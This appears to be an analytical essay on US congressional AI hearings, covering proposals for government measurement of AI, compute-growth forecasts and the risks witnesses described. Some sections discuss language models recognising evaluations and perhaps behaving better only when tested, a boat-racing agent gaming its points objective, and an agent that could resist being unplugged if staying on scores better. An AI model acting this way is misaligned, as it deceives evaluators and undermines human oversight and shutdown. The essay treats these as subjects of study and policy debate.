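Whittlestone and Clark suggest that governments publish rankings, for example of the fairest AI systems, much as the Energy Star label identifies efficient appliances. Buyers would be better informed, and companies would compete for the top places. The ranking would deliberately turn a measure into a target, which Clark had warned Hurd about in 2018 when he said that you get whatever you optimize for.

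Suppose the ranking compares a face-recognition system's error rates for men and women, and then for people with lighter and darker skin. One company's system makes no errors on lighter-skinned men or darker-skinned women, but errs on 10 percent of lighter-skinned women and 10 percent of darker-skinned men. If the four groups are the same size, the error rate is 5 percent for men, women, lighter-skinned people and darker-skinned people alike. The system therefore gets a perfect fairness score, even though all its errors are on two of the four groups.

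Better tests help, such as the harder versions of ImageNet that Whittlestone and Clark point to. One contains natural photographs that AI systems often misclassify, and another contains cartoons and sculptures of the kinds of objects photographed in the original. If a system's score rises on ImageNet but not on these, the system has improved at the test more than at recognizing objects. A public agency could also keep some of its test questions secret and replace them regularly, as examiners do.

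A score can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose testers ask a model each of 100 questions ten times, and it answers 98 of them correctly at least once but only 85 correctly every time. The first score measures the best the model can do, so someone who wants to know how reliable it is needs the second.

Government needs to know both a system's best performance and its worst, because a single published score would mislead users who need the other measure. An agency that wants early warning of a dangerous capability should look at the best performance, because an attacker can try again until something works. A hospital buying a diagnostic tool should look at the worst. Even a system that gets each step of a job right 97 percent of the time will complete twenty steps without a mistake only about 54 percent of the time, if its errors are independent.

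Competitions also "catalyze progress" in what they measure, as Clark wrote when he recommended them. This is awkward for Connolly's problem, because a contest in automated hacking gives early warning of better attack tools by encouraging people to build them. Whittlestone and Clark also hope that better evaluation will speed up robotics, although they write that progress in that field could alter the military balance between countries and put many jobs at risk.

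Competitions do not always speed up progress. Amazon held three annual contests for robots that pick items and stow them on shelves, then stopped after 2017, as Whittlestone and Clark understand it because progress had disappointed the company. A government that wants information without accelerating progress could avoid offering prizes and instead have experts assess new capabilities by reading research papers. Whittlestone and Clark note that this may yield the same insights as a competition for much less money.

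### Models that recognize a test

A test is informative only if the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Clark and Brockman's image classifiers gave no reason to doubt this, but recent language models do. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test material from records of real use. Given one example of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test material as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for humans and 50 percent for guessing.

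This makes an improved result hard to interpret. Suppose a government tester gives two versions of a model realistic chances to attack other people's software. The old version attacks in 30 runs out of 100 and the new version in 10, but the new version also states more often that it is being tested. The new version may behave better, or it may be better at spotting a test, and the attack rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

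A questionnaire about ethics would not settle the matter, because a model that recognizes a test may also give the answers that testers want. Testers could make the scenario more realistic by letting the model work on the open internet, but then a failed test could harm people who had not agreed to take part. They could instead study how models behave with real users, but only the developer has the records they would need.

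### What companies need not reveal

Clark complained in 2018 that developers of self-driving cars kept their performance figures secret. The 2021 paper's proposal would still allow this. In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark say that governments would analyse what is commercially available, with no more access than "a standard customer could expect to get". They do not want governments to demand companies' internal intellectual property.

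This limit makes the proposal cheaper and easier for companies to accept, but it also weakens the early warning. A customer can test a product only once it is on sale, which may be too late if the product is dangerous. Whittlestone and Clark hope to make up for this by watching inputs. For language models, research had found a direct relationship between the computing power used in development and what the finished system could do. An official who knows which companies are using large amounts of computing therefore has some idea of who will soon have the most capable models. Customers cannot see how much computing a developer uses either, but officials can estimate it from papers, as OpenAI did, as long as developers describe their training in public. When developers stop, somebody has to ask them. The paper allows for companies to share confidential information about security threats with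 government, but it does not say that they should have to.

*The Closing Window* drops this restraint and calls for mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, along with legal protection for whistleblowing employees. It also says that benchmarks often miss important capabilities, which is a good reason to want incident reports as well as scores. A required report is still the company's own account, so government would still need the public expertise Clark argued for in order to check it, though the paper's proposals no longer treat expertise without compulsion as enough.

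### Measurement without legal power

At a 2019 hearing, Whittaker asked Congress to mandate impact assessments and to make companies waive trade secrecy where it hinders oversight. She later told Marshall that companies should be liable for the harm their systems cause, and that the people with the most power within those companies should bear the most responsibility.

In the impact assessment she described, assessors first examine the data, design and incentives behind a system. Then they look at where someone plans to use it. In a workplace, for example, they ask whether it protects employees' rights or merely extracts more work from them. They also consult the people it will affect, who often know things about how it works that engineers do not.

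This would catch harms that tests of accuracy miss. Whittaker's example was the software in Amazon's warehouses, which she said tracks workers against a set rate, issues warnings and can dismiss people automatically. Such a system might count every parcel correctly, but the objection is to how Amazon treats its workers, which a benchmark doesn't measure.

McNerney doubted that companies could open up their secrets while competing with China. Whittaker replied that she did not want everything open to everyone. Access would go to independent auditors and to researchers studying bias, accuracy and the settings in which people use AI. This is a fair answer on secrecy, but her demand for assessments is harder to defend as it stands because it covers every AI system. A spam filter does not need the same scrutiny as software that helps decide who gets bail. Someone would have to decide which systems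 need more scrutiny, and good measurement would help.

Clark told the same hearing that government should bring universities and industry together to create tools like impact assessments. In the meantime, his proposals would let companies sell systems that nobody has measured. Whittaker's would bar anyone from using a system until it has been assessed, which would shift the risk of not knowing how a system performs from the public to companies.

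Publicity sometimes works without legal force. Whittlestone and Clark report that IBM responded to Gender Shades by updating its systems to show less bias. Amazon received similar findings about a similar product and, by Buolamwini's account, attacked the research. A government that can only publish results therefore depends on companies choosing to act on them.

Measurement can also become a reason to wait. At the end of the April 2018 hearing, Clark told Hurd that he had learned to measure twice and cut once after building a terrible table, and he recommended that Congress and the agencies do more measuring too. Shapiro, who wanted light regulation, had already said he liked the idea of measurement. He expected Congress to concentrate on goals "rather than come up with immediate solutions".

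Waiting for data can make a policy too late for some of the people it is meant to help. In 2019 Sherrill asked how education should change to prepare students for an economy with AI. Clark said the country needed "a real study" of AI's effects before deciding what to teach children. He was right that nobody had the data, but a fourteen-year-old at the time of the hearing would have left school by 2023.

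Congress can reduce this problem by deciding in advance what happens if the measurements are late. For example, it could give NIST two years to publish a test for hiring software, and bar federal agencies from buying untested hiring software after that date, whether or not the test is ready.

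## The computing trend and the claim that AGI might come soon

At the June 2018 hearing, Brockman told legislators that AGI might be "in reach sooner than commonly expected". His main reason was the measurement in *AI and compute* (2018), which OpenAI had published six weeks earlier. He did not say that AGI would be in reach that soon, and he gave no date.

### From three inputs to an open question

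AI systems, Brockman wrote, rest on algorithms, data and compute. He argued that data and compute were both becoming less of an obstacle.

Most systems had learned from labelled examples, which are slow to produce. Newer systems could learn from unlabelled text, as one of OpenAI's language models had done with 7,000 books. Developers could also use compute to generate training data. If they simulated a robot, for example, the amount of data was limited only by the computing power they had to run the simulation.

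The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.5 months. Brockman attributed this partly to faster computers and partly to better ways of training on many computers at once. He expected the trend to continue because OpenAI was tracking more than 45 hardware startups, most of which were building on proven technology. In writing, he said only that "substantial increases in compute each year" were possible for at least five years. When speaking, he made the same five-year claim about the doubling rate itself. He compared the growth to a phone battery that goes from lasting a day to lasting 800 years and then, five years later, 100 million years.

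The remaining question was whether all this compute, along with near-term improvements in algorithms, would be enough for AGI, or whether developers would have to wait for a breakthrough. Brockman wrote that OpenAI did not know, and that it seemed unwise to be too confident in either direction.

This conclusion is careful but weak, because a legislator who hears that nobody can rule out early AGI still doesn't know whether the chance is 1 percent or 30 percent, which would require very different preparations. Brockman forecast only compute, though he wanted Congress to move from intuition to forecasts.

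### Checking the arithmetic

A 300,000-fold rise is about 18.2 doublings, which take 64 months, or 5.3 years, at 3.5 months each. The table compares this growth with Moore's law, the long-standing tendency of chips to double in power every 18 months to two years. Brockman used the 18-month figure.

| Case | Period | Doubling time | Doublings | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rise OpenAI reported | 5.3 years | 3.5 months | 18.2 | 300,000-fold |
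| Moore's law over the same period | 5.3 years | 18 months | 3.5 | 12-fold |
| Six full years at OpenAI's rate | 6 years | 3.5 months | 20.6 | 1.6 million-fold |
| Brockman's forecast | 5 years | 3.5 months | 17.1 | 145,000-fold |
| Moore's law over the forecast period | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 | 10-fold |

Brockman's "six years" was therefore imprecise. The 300,000-fold rise runs from AlexNet, the image-recognition network that Sutskever's team built in 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that DeepMind published in October 2017. Six full years at the same rate would have produced five times as much growth. His comparison with Moore's law still holds because the 12-fold figure also covers 5.3 years. His battery comparison holds too, because 800 years is 292,000 days, and going from 800 years to 100 million is a 125,000-fold increase.

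OpenAI estimated the compute behind each system in one of two ways. If a paper described the network fully, OpenAI counted the additions and multiplications for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples processed. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of their peak speed. For AlexNet the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, a unit of about 10²⁰ operations. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. That is accurate enough here, because a threefold error in the estimate for the last system would change the total of 18 doublings by only 1.6.

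OpenAI later revised its summary of the study. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, quoted the original wording, which has the figures Brockman gave to Congress. The revision shortened the doubling time from 3.5 months to 3.4 and lengthened that of Moore's law from 18 months to two years, which reduced the increase Moore's law would have yielded from 12-fold to 7-fold. The 300,000-fold rise did not change, so the contrast with Moore's law became starker mainly because OpenAI chose a slower version of Moore's law. Even the small change from 3.5 to 3.4 months raises the projected growth over five years from 145,000-fold to about 205,000-fold.

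In November 2019 OpenAI also published an addendum that extended the data back to 1959. Before 2012, compute had doubled about every two years. Clark, Brockman and their co-authors were "very uncertain" about the future, but still saw many reasons why the rapid growth might continue.

### How much compute actually grew

Brockman's five years ended in June 2023. The largest training run by then with a published estimate was for GPT-4, a language model OpenAI had released that March. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that the run took 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

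Epoch gives no figure for the largest training run of 2018, but its other estimates imply a baseline. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Epoch puts GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ operations, so AlphaGo Zero used about 2 × 10²³. If nobody trained anything larger in 2018, the record for training compute rose about 100-fold by the time of GPT-4, whereas Brockman's rate implied a 145,000-fold rise. Google's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ operations, still only 250 times the baseline.

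AlphaGo Zero is an awkward baseline because most of its compute went into simulating games to generate data. Epoch prefers to exclude it when calculating trends, which makes Brockman's forecast somewhat less inaccurate. Without it and a related system, the compute used by the largest models grew about 4.2-fold a year after 2018, or 1,300-fold over five years. The forecast is then too high by a factor of about 110.

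The trend ended long before 2023. If it had continued, GPT-3 would have used more than 400 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

Sevilla and colleagues offer an explanation. They gathered 123 systems, compared with OpenAI's 15, and found what looked like two trends. The compute used to train ordinary systems doubled about every six months. From late 2015, large companies also began to train models that needed 10 to 100 times as much compute as others of the time. Compute for these larger models doubled only about every ten months. OpenAI had fitted one line to both groups. Five years of doubling every six months gives roughly 1,000-fold growth, and a single 100-fold jump brings the total to 100,000-fold, which is not far from OpenAI's figure on this scale. The jump happened once, but a line fitted through it implies that such growth will continue. Sevilla and colleagues say they are not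 confident in the division between the two groups, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

Cost was also a problem for the forecast. OpenAI believed that the largest runs of the time used hardware costing a few million dollars. If the figure was $5 million, a 145,000-fold increase would have cost $725 billion at 2018 prices, or about $70 billion if chips delivered ten times as much computing per dollar. OpenAI warned in the study that cost would eventually limit the trend, but pointed to the trillion dollars the world spent on hardware each year and concluded that "absolute limits remain far away". At the study's rate of roughly tenfold growth a year, and without cheaper chips, spending on one machine would rise from $5 million to a trillion dollars in little more than five years.

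Compute has continued to grow quickly since then. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power rose about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. It would have risen 116-fold at Brockman's rate and about 2.5-fold under Moore's law. The estimate counts all of OpenAI's chips, so it doesn't show how large any single training run was. Worldwide, the AI computing capacity that companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023.

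Brockman's premise about data has held up better. Language models did learn from huge amounts of unlabelled text, as he expected, but the quality of the text made a great difference. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different combinations of the publicly known training methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest models used about a two-millionth of GPT-4's compute, so the proportions may differ at full scale. Still, improving data remained one of the main ways to make progress, even though data was no longer scarce in the way Brockman described.

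### Lipinski's question

Brockman contradicted almost everyone who had addressed the subject at the hearings. In April, Lyons had told Hurd's subcommittee that general AI was "probably decades" away. In June, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, Persons said it was "unlikely to be fully achieved for decades if at all".

Lipinski noticed the disagreement and asked Brockman whether the GAO was missing something. Brockman said he did not know its report well enough to comment. He complained that much of the debate rested on emotion or intuition, and argued for projecting from evidence. He spoke of "ten orders of magnitude" of growth in compute over about a decade, which is roughly the product of the past 300,000-fold rise and the expected 145,000-fold rise. He said this meant that "we're in a fog" for the next five years and that confident projections were hard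 to make, not that AGI would happen soon.

Persons agreed that computing power, data and algorithms were all advancing together, but said many people in the field were "mildly skeptical" about how soon general AI would come. He said the problems were extremely complex, and that analysing large datasets from every side was harder to do than to talk about. He also said human intelligence was hard to imitate because nobody had properly defined or understood it. He added that the GAO's experts expected AI to augment people more than replace them, before Lipinski ran short of time and cut him off.

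The two positions are closer than they sounded. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance of AGI within ten years can agree with Persons that it is unlikely and with Brockman that nobody should rule it out.

Persons relied on the judgement of experts, which deserves some weight, but he gave no measurements of how far away general AI was. His point about defining intelligence also doesn't apply to OpenAI's definition of AGI, which concerns performance at work and doesn't require anyone to understand intelligence. Brockman had measurements, but only of compute, which is an input to AI. Neither man estimated how much compute AGI would need, and without that estimate, even a correct forecast of compute is little help in predicting when AGI will arrive.

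OpenAI's own study had given a reason for caution about compute. In an appendix, the researchers listed important results that had needed very little of it. One was *Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and its successors. OpenAI estimated that it took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, less than a ten-thousandth of what AlphaGo Zero used.

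Weber then asked how anyone could train for new jobs if the technology was moving as fast as Brockman thought. Brockman answered that he did not think "we have much ability to change the timeline", because so many organisations were involved, and that OpenAI looked at the trends to see what would be possible and when. That is a surprisingly passive view for the co-founder of a laboratory that was contributing to the trend, and whose own chart included an OpenAI system that played Dota 2.

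### A new trend line in 2026

Eight years later, OpenAI published another trend, this time in what training achieves. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that AI developers compare their models by pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when it learns to predict text. To calculate the loss, researchers give the model text it has not seen, note the probability it assigned to each piece that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A model that predicted every piece correctly and with certainty would score zero.

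GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reported that a model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expected further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI hedged as Brockman had but this time named a year, saying that a similar wave of advances in pretraining itself could "conceivably" come as soon as 2027.

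In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the scores for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Across 13 OpenAI models, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of Pachocki's range, would take about three years at the older rate and five months at the newer one.

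The newer rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI was catching up, having failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. According to gw, Brockman had described Spud, the model at the bend in the curve, as two years of research coming to fruition. If this is right, METR's steep line has the same weakness as OpenAI's in 2018, because it presents a one-time jump as a rate of growth. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but the explanation is worth testing before anyone extrapolates.

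The measure also misses a great deal of progress. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. By contrast, Epoch AI found that its index of AI capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, well before the bend in OpenAI's curve. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text from its own code.

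Other developers can at least add their own figures. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in response, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit on AI development.

### What forecasters expect now

Some researchers now expect AGI very soon. Three weeks before the analysis of OpenAI's loss, METR published an investigation of how much Anthropic's AI was speeding up the company's research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that if this acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human.

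Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, read the same investigation and became much more confident that AI would soon fully automate AI research. Davidson was less sure that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. More AI labour had already roughly doubled the speed of progress, which rules out the view that a compute shortage would prevent any large speed-up. But compute for experiments could still become a bottleneck later, so the quantity Brockman measured in 2018 remains central to the argument.

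In 2018, "decades" meant 2038 at the earliest. Cotra's extrapolation implies superintelligence by late 2027. Davidson expects AI to automate AI research soon, though he is less sure that superintelligence would follow. Brockman's advice to take early AGI seriously therefore looks much better now than Persons's "if at all".

His compute forecast has not held up. Over the five years he described, the compute used in the largest training run rose about 100-fold, compared with 10-fold under Moore's law and 145,000-fold at the rate he gave. He was right that AI compute would outpace Moore's law and that it would matter. Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over a decade to larger scale. But AI improved dramatically with a tiny fraction of the compute he had predicted. An agency that tracked only the size of the largest training run would have seen almost no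 growth between 2017 and 2020. In 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3, it could easily have told Congress that the risk of a surprise was falling.

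## The dangers described to legislators

Brockman wanted Congress to prepare for early AGI because he thought it could be dangerous. Clark hardly mentioned AGI at the hearings before and after Brockman's. Both worked for OpenAI, so they either disagreed about the risks or described different parts of one view to different committees.

### Misuse, accidents and lost jobs

In his April 2018 statement, Clark introduced OpenAI as a company that wanted "powerful artificial intelligence" to benefit humanity. The Charter, which he appended, uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) instead. That term appears nowhere else in the document, so a legislator who didn't read the appendix would not have learned that OpenAI was trying to build AGI.

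Clark wrote most about misuse. People had used deepfake software to put celebrities' faces on actors in pornographic films, and a demonstration at MIT had mapped Donald Trump's face onto Barack Obama's. He called the possible consequences for propaganda "chilling and real". He also wrote that there was no sign that deepfakes had directly harmed anyone. That is hard to accept, since the celebrities had not agreed to appear in pornography.

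Clark took other examples from a report that OpenAI had co-written. Attackers might use off-the-shelf AI to improve their hacking, or use the cleaning robots that would soon be on sale to carry bombs. He called such technology dual use, meaning it can be used for both good and harm. The AI that finds tumours in X-rays can also help someone track or target a person, and none of these misuses requires AGI or even a malfunction.

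Clark also warned that AI makes mistakes that "seem alien to its human developers". These might cause accidents, or keep AI out of work that demands guarantees of reliability. He thought more safety research might solve the problem, or at least some of it. He also worried about automation's effect on politics as well as incomes. Automation had already enriched places like Silicon Valley while other regions lost work, and he argued that this inequality made people lose faith in their representatives and ultimately fed extremism.

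### Why rapid change is dangerous

Two months later, Brockman told the House Science subcommittees that the "core danger" of AGI was its potential to cause change so rapid that people could end up somewhere undesirable before they realized where they were heading. He expected the world after AGI to differ more from today's than today's does from the world of the 1500s.

Speed is dangerous because it leaves less time to correct mistakes, but it can also be useful, and Brockman expected AGI to bring faster progress against disease. According to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, he compared AGI to the internet, whose designers forgot about security and left others to spend 30 years fixing the results. He asked members to imagine the internet's whole history happening much faster. A flaw that takes five years to find and fix would last for a small part of the transition if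 a technology took 60 years to spread, but for nearly all of it if the technology spread in six.

Brockman gave three ways in which rapid change could go wrong:

- Machines could pursue goals that their operators had specified badly.
- Malicious people could subvert systems already in use. He later mentioned a hacker taking over a fleet of self-driving cars, and a printed patch that could make a car misread a stop sign.
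- The economy could grow out of control "for its own sake rather than in order to improve human lives".

Runaway growth is the hardest of these dangers to picture. He did not explain it at the hearing, but his written statement helps somewhat. In it, he asked whether all humans would remain "meaningful actors in society" after AGI, or only those who owned a share in the technology. Output could keep rising in an economy where most people had neither work nor influence. He also compared a badly specified AI goal to what happened to the investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008, which suggests that companies can pursue the wrong target too.

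Brockman's list of dangers was evidently loose. When Marc Veasey of Texas asked about doomsday scenarios, Brockman again named malicious people and unsafe technology, but replaced runaway growth with the question of who would own AGI and what values it would have. Safety research can help with badly specified goals and better security can help against hackers, but ownership is a political question, and Brockman's main recommendation, measuring AI progress, does little to answer it.

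### The race and the promise to help a rival

Brockman also warned that a military race towards AGI would press countries to "gamble with safety" by deploying it before they had checked that it was safe. Suppose two countries each need a year to test their systems, but each fears that the other will deploy in six months. Both may halve their testing, although both would prefer to finish it. Brockman said that similar considerations applied to less advanced AI. He advised policymakers to prepare for international coordination, because a more adversarial climate would make a good outcome less likely.

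Many members were more worried about losing an AI race. Smith had quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI would rule the world. Weber, who was out of time, asked the panel for a yes or no on whether losing "dominance in AI" would put the United States in a really bad spot. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology recorded a yes from all three witnesses, including Brockman. Someone can consistently think that falling behind is bad and that racing is dangerous, and people who think both will find a race hard to stop. But Brockman's one-word answer gave Weber a reason to race and left out the warning that racing is dangerous.

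OpenAI had promised in its Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Brockman's written statement included the promise without the trigger, and in his speech he mentioned only refusing "a race to the bottom on safety". Clark had given a different committee a copy of the Charter with the full wording.

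The promise has merit because it would remove a competitor when the leading project was most tempted to hurry, and OpenAI would give up the chance to be first. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious enough to deserve help, and a laboratory that has competed for years has a motive to decide that its rival is not. If the rival really is careless, the promise does not apply, so OpenAI may keep racing when a race is most dangerous. A secret military project would probably not qualify either.

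The trigger also requires a forecast, and Brockman had told Lipinski that confident forecasts would be hard to make for five years. Nobody can tell whether OpenAI should stop competing without being able to distinguish a 30 percent chance of AGI within two years from a 60 percent chance. OpenAI would also need to know much about its rival's progress, but it expected to publish less of its own research in future, and rivals with the same safety concerns would presumably do the same.

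### "Good enough" AI and the boat race

In June 2019 Clark wrote that AI had recently become "good enough" for companies to deploy widely. He dated the change to around 2017, when Google began calling itself an "AI first" company. He warned that good enough is not ideal, and that people should ask what a system is good enough at and for whom.

Clark divided AI failures into two classes. The first, process failures, come from the way people develop a system, and typically appear when the system meets something they did not prepare it for. Google Photos labelled a Black man as a gorilla, and Clark thought this was probably because Google had collected too little suitable data and had not tested the product enough. He also cited a STAT News report that IBM's Watson sometimes recommended "unsafe and incorrect" cancer treatments. He blamed poorly chosen data and a poor process for collecting opinions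 on which treatments worked.

A failure of the learning algorithm comes from how the system learns or what its designers tell it to achieve. Some systems are brittle. In one study, an image-recognition system failed to classify other things in an ordinary picture after researchers added an elephant to it. Other systems fulfil "the specification but not the spirit" of their instructions. Clark's best example of this was a boat race.

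OpenAI had trained a system to play a boat-racing video game. Players with more points usually won, so OpenAI told the system to get as many points as possible. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets over and over while the boat caught fire. Brockman had described this experiment to Congress a year earlier, in written answers that appear in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2018). He added that the system timed its turns to hit the targets just as they reappeared, and that the boat crashed into other boats.

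A made-up example shows why this is difficult to fix. Suppose racing straight to the finish takes 100 seconds and earns 1,000 points, while circling in the lagoon earns 15 points a second for up to 600 seconds. Circling the whole time earns 9,000 points, so the system never finishes the race.

The designers might add a bonus of 10,000 points for crossing the line. Racing straight there would then earn 11,000 points, but circling for 500 seconds first would earn 18,500. They could also deduct 20 points for every second on the course, which would make circling a losing strategy because it earns only 15 points per second. But to know that 20 points was enough, they would need to know how much circling earns, which means they would already have found the bug.

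Clark counted the boat race as an algorithm failure, although the algorithm maximized the score it was given and people had chosen the wrong score. He acknowledged that some failures in this class come from human mistakes about objectives. The two classes can be separated more clearly by whether the failure becomes less common as the system gets better at its task. A photo classifier mislabels fewer people when it has more of the right data, but a better boat-racing system still circles the lagoon, only more efficiently.

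Clark also expected the technical weaknesses of AI to "scale up" with the computing power that developers put into it, unless they found smarter algorithms and society found better ways to govern the developers. Brockman's argument about early AGI relied on the same growth in computing power.

Clark judged that process failures were, for the time being, more common than algorithm failures and mattered more to society. He thought algorithm failures were less common outside research but might become significant in the long term. His examples support this, since Google Photos and Watson were real products and the boat existed only in a game. But he counted recommendation engines as examples of both kinds of failure. A company might reward its system for holding viewers' attention, which can lead them to extremist videos, and then neglect to study the effect on them. Many companies already used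 such systems, so mistaken objectives were perhaps more common in 2019 than he suggested.

Clark's two classes also leave out harm from systems that work as intended. According to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, Whittaker told the same hearing that even perfectly accurate AI could threaten basic freedoms if someone used it to track and control vulnerable people. The classes also omit deliberate misuse, which was Clark's main subject in 2018. He had discussed it two weeks before this hearing, when he testified to the Intelligence Committee about deepfakes.

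### What the other witnesses feared

Persons answered Veasey's doomsday question after Brockman and said he agreed with Brockman. But he advised members to be "clear-eyed about what the risks actually are", and not to let entertaining science-fiction stories lead them to assume the technology could do far more than it can. He told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that the risks of automated vehicles differ from those of AI in financial services, so government should work out the risks with the people in each field.

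This is good advice for narrow AI, because cars and banks already have regulators who understand them. It is less useful for AGI, which would affect most fields at once. Persons also had little evidence about AGI. When Comstock and Neal Dunn of Florida sent him written questions about AGI attacks and psychopathic AI, he replied that the GAO's assessment had not covered those topics. He could reasonably warn against exaggeration, but he had no study showing that the long-term risk was small.

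When Elizabeth Esty of Connecticut asked about ethics and the narrow range of people building AI, Li replied that if the field still lacked diversity in 20 years, "that would be my doomsday scenario". She wanted everyone to have a chance at the jobs AI created, and thought a wider range of people would make the field more inventive. She also feared injustice, such as face recognition that works best on white men, or biased algorithms that decide on loans.

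In written answers, Li cautioned against making AGI the focus of research. She said AI researchers did not agree on whether the distinction between AI and AGI was necessary, or even made sense, and that AI was already affecting finance, criminal justice and healthcare. In the same House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology record, Carbonell, who had missed the hearing, partly disagreed with her view of bias. He wrote that biased systems come mainly from biased training data, and that a researcher's gender, race or ethnicity "is not directly a data-biasing factor", but he accepted that researchers' backgrounds affect which problems they choose to study.

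Carbonell is right that a diverse team can build a biased system from bad data, though such a team may be more likely to include someone who thinks to check the data. Diversity offers less protection against the first danger Brockman described, because people of any background could have assumed that a boat with more points was winning the race.

Buolamwini preferred to cite harms that researchers had already measured. Besides her own tests of Amazon's product, she cited a study in which facial-analysis systems performed poorly on older adults with dementia, though researchers hoped the technology would detect pain. She also described a transgender Uber driver who reported that she had to pass 100 identity checks in 18 months before losing her account. According to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, she warned that such errors can spread quickly because more than 100,000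 developers used facial analysis from one company, Megvii.

Besides bias, she was concerned about uses in which better accuracy does more harm. A vision system that helps a car avoid pedestrians could also help an armed drone find people. She therefore wanted to rule out some uses altogether.

### Extinction and the Neanderthals

Members of Congress described the most extreme dangers more directly than OpenAI's witnesses did. Comstock quoted Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, calling AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". She asked whether people might one day lose control of machines they had made, though she thought the idea sounded far-fetched.

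In 2019 Brad Sherman of California said that the last time a new level of intelligence came to the planet, it did not work out well for the Neanderthals, and that this time "we are the Neanderthal". According to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology transcript, he asked what percentage of AI research was meant to detect and prevent self-awareness and ambition.

Clark gave no percentage, but said OpenAI had a safety team working on the problem that a computer may achieve its objective in a way that is "incredibly harmful to people". He said one could try to have systems learn people's values. Sherman objected that he didn't "want to be replaced by a really nice new form of intelligence".

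Sherman and Clark had different dangers in mind. Sherman worried about a survival instinct, which he thought animals had and computers so far lacked, since a computer does not seem to care if someone unplugs it. But an example in Clark's written statement suggests that a system can be dangerous without one. A game-playing agent killed itself at the end of the first level to avoid losing in the second. It had no instinct to live or die, but dying gave it a better result. A capable enough system could resist being unplugged for the same reason, if staying on gave it a better result. Clark did not make this argument, though it would have answered Sherman's question better than a promise of good values.

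Sherman also objected to Buolamwini telling Beyer that worrying about conscious AI can be a distraction. He said that computers that drive cars should not hit children, but that this was no reason to dismiss the larger danger. His reasoning holds, because present harms are not evidence against future ones. But Buolamwini's point was about attention, which is limited in a two-hour hearing.

Neither Clark nor Brockman mentioned human extinction in his written statements for the three hearings, or aloud at the two House Science hearings. Clark came closest in April 2018, when he called the adequacy of AI regulation "a question of existential importance to basically the world", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. He may have meant extinction, or only that the question was very important.

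Brockman tended to reassure members, and recommended "neither panic nor a lack of caution". Dunn's question about psychopathic AI referred to Norman, a system that MIT researchers had deliberately trained on frightening images, and Brockman warned him not to take it as evidence that AI might develop such traits by itself. But he also said that nobody knew how hard it would be to make AGI follow its operators' values, and that some people thought it would be "unimaginably difficult". Members could infer from this and his forecast of enormous change that things might go extremely badly, but he did not say how badly.

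### One view or two

Much of the difference between the testimonies comes from what the committees asked for. AGI was on the agenda in June 2018 but not in 2019. Clark openly adapted to this, writing that "for the purposes of this hearing" he would discuss a narrow subset of AI. He used the same phrase to introduce his judgement that process failures mattered more, which is odd because a hearing's topic does not affect how many failures occur.

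Brockman and Clark both used the boat race example, and both referred members to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, later became head of Anthropic. Brockman wrote that bias, privacy and fairness needed serious attention, and Clark wrote that algorithm failures might matter more in the long term.

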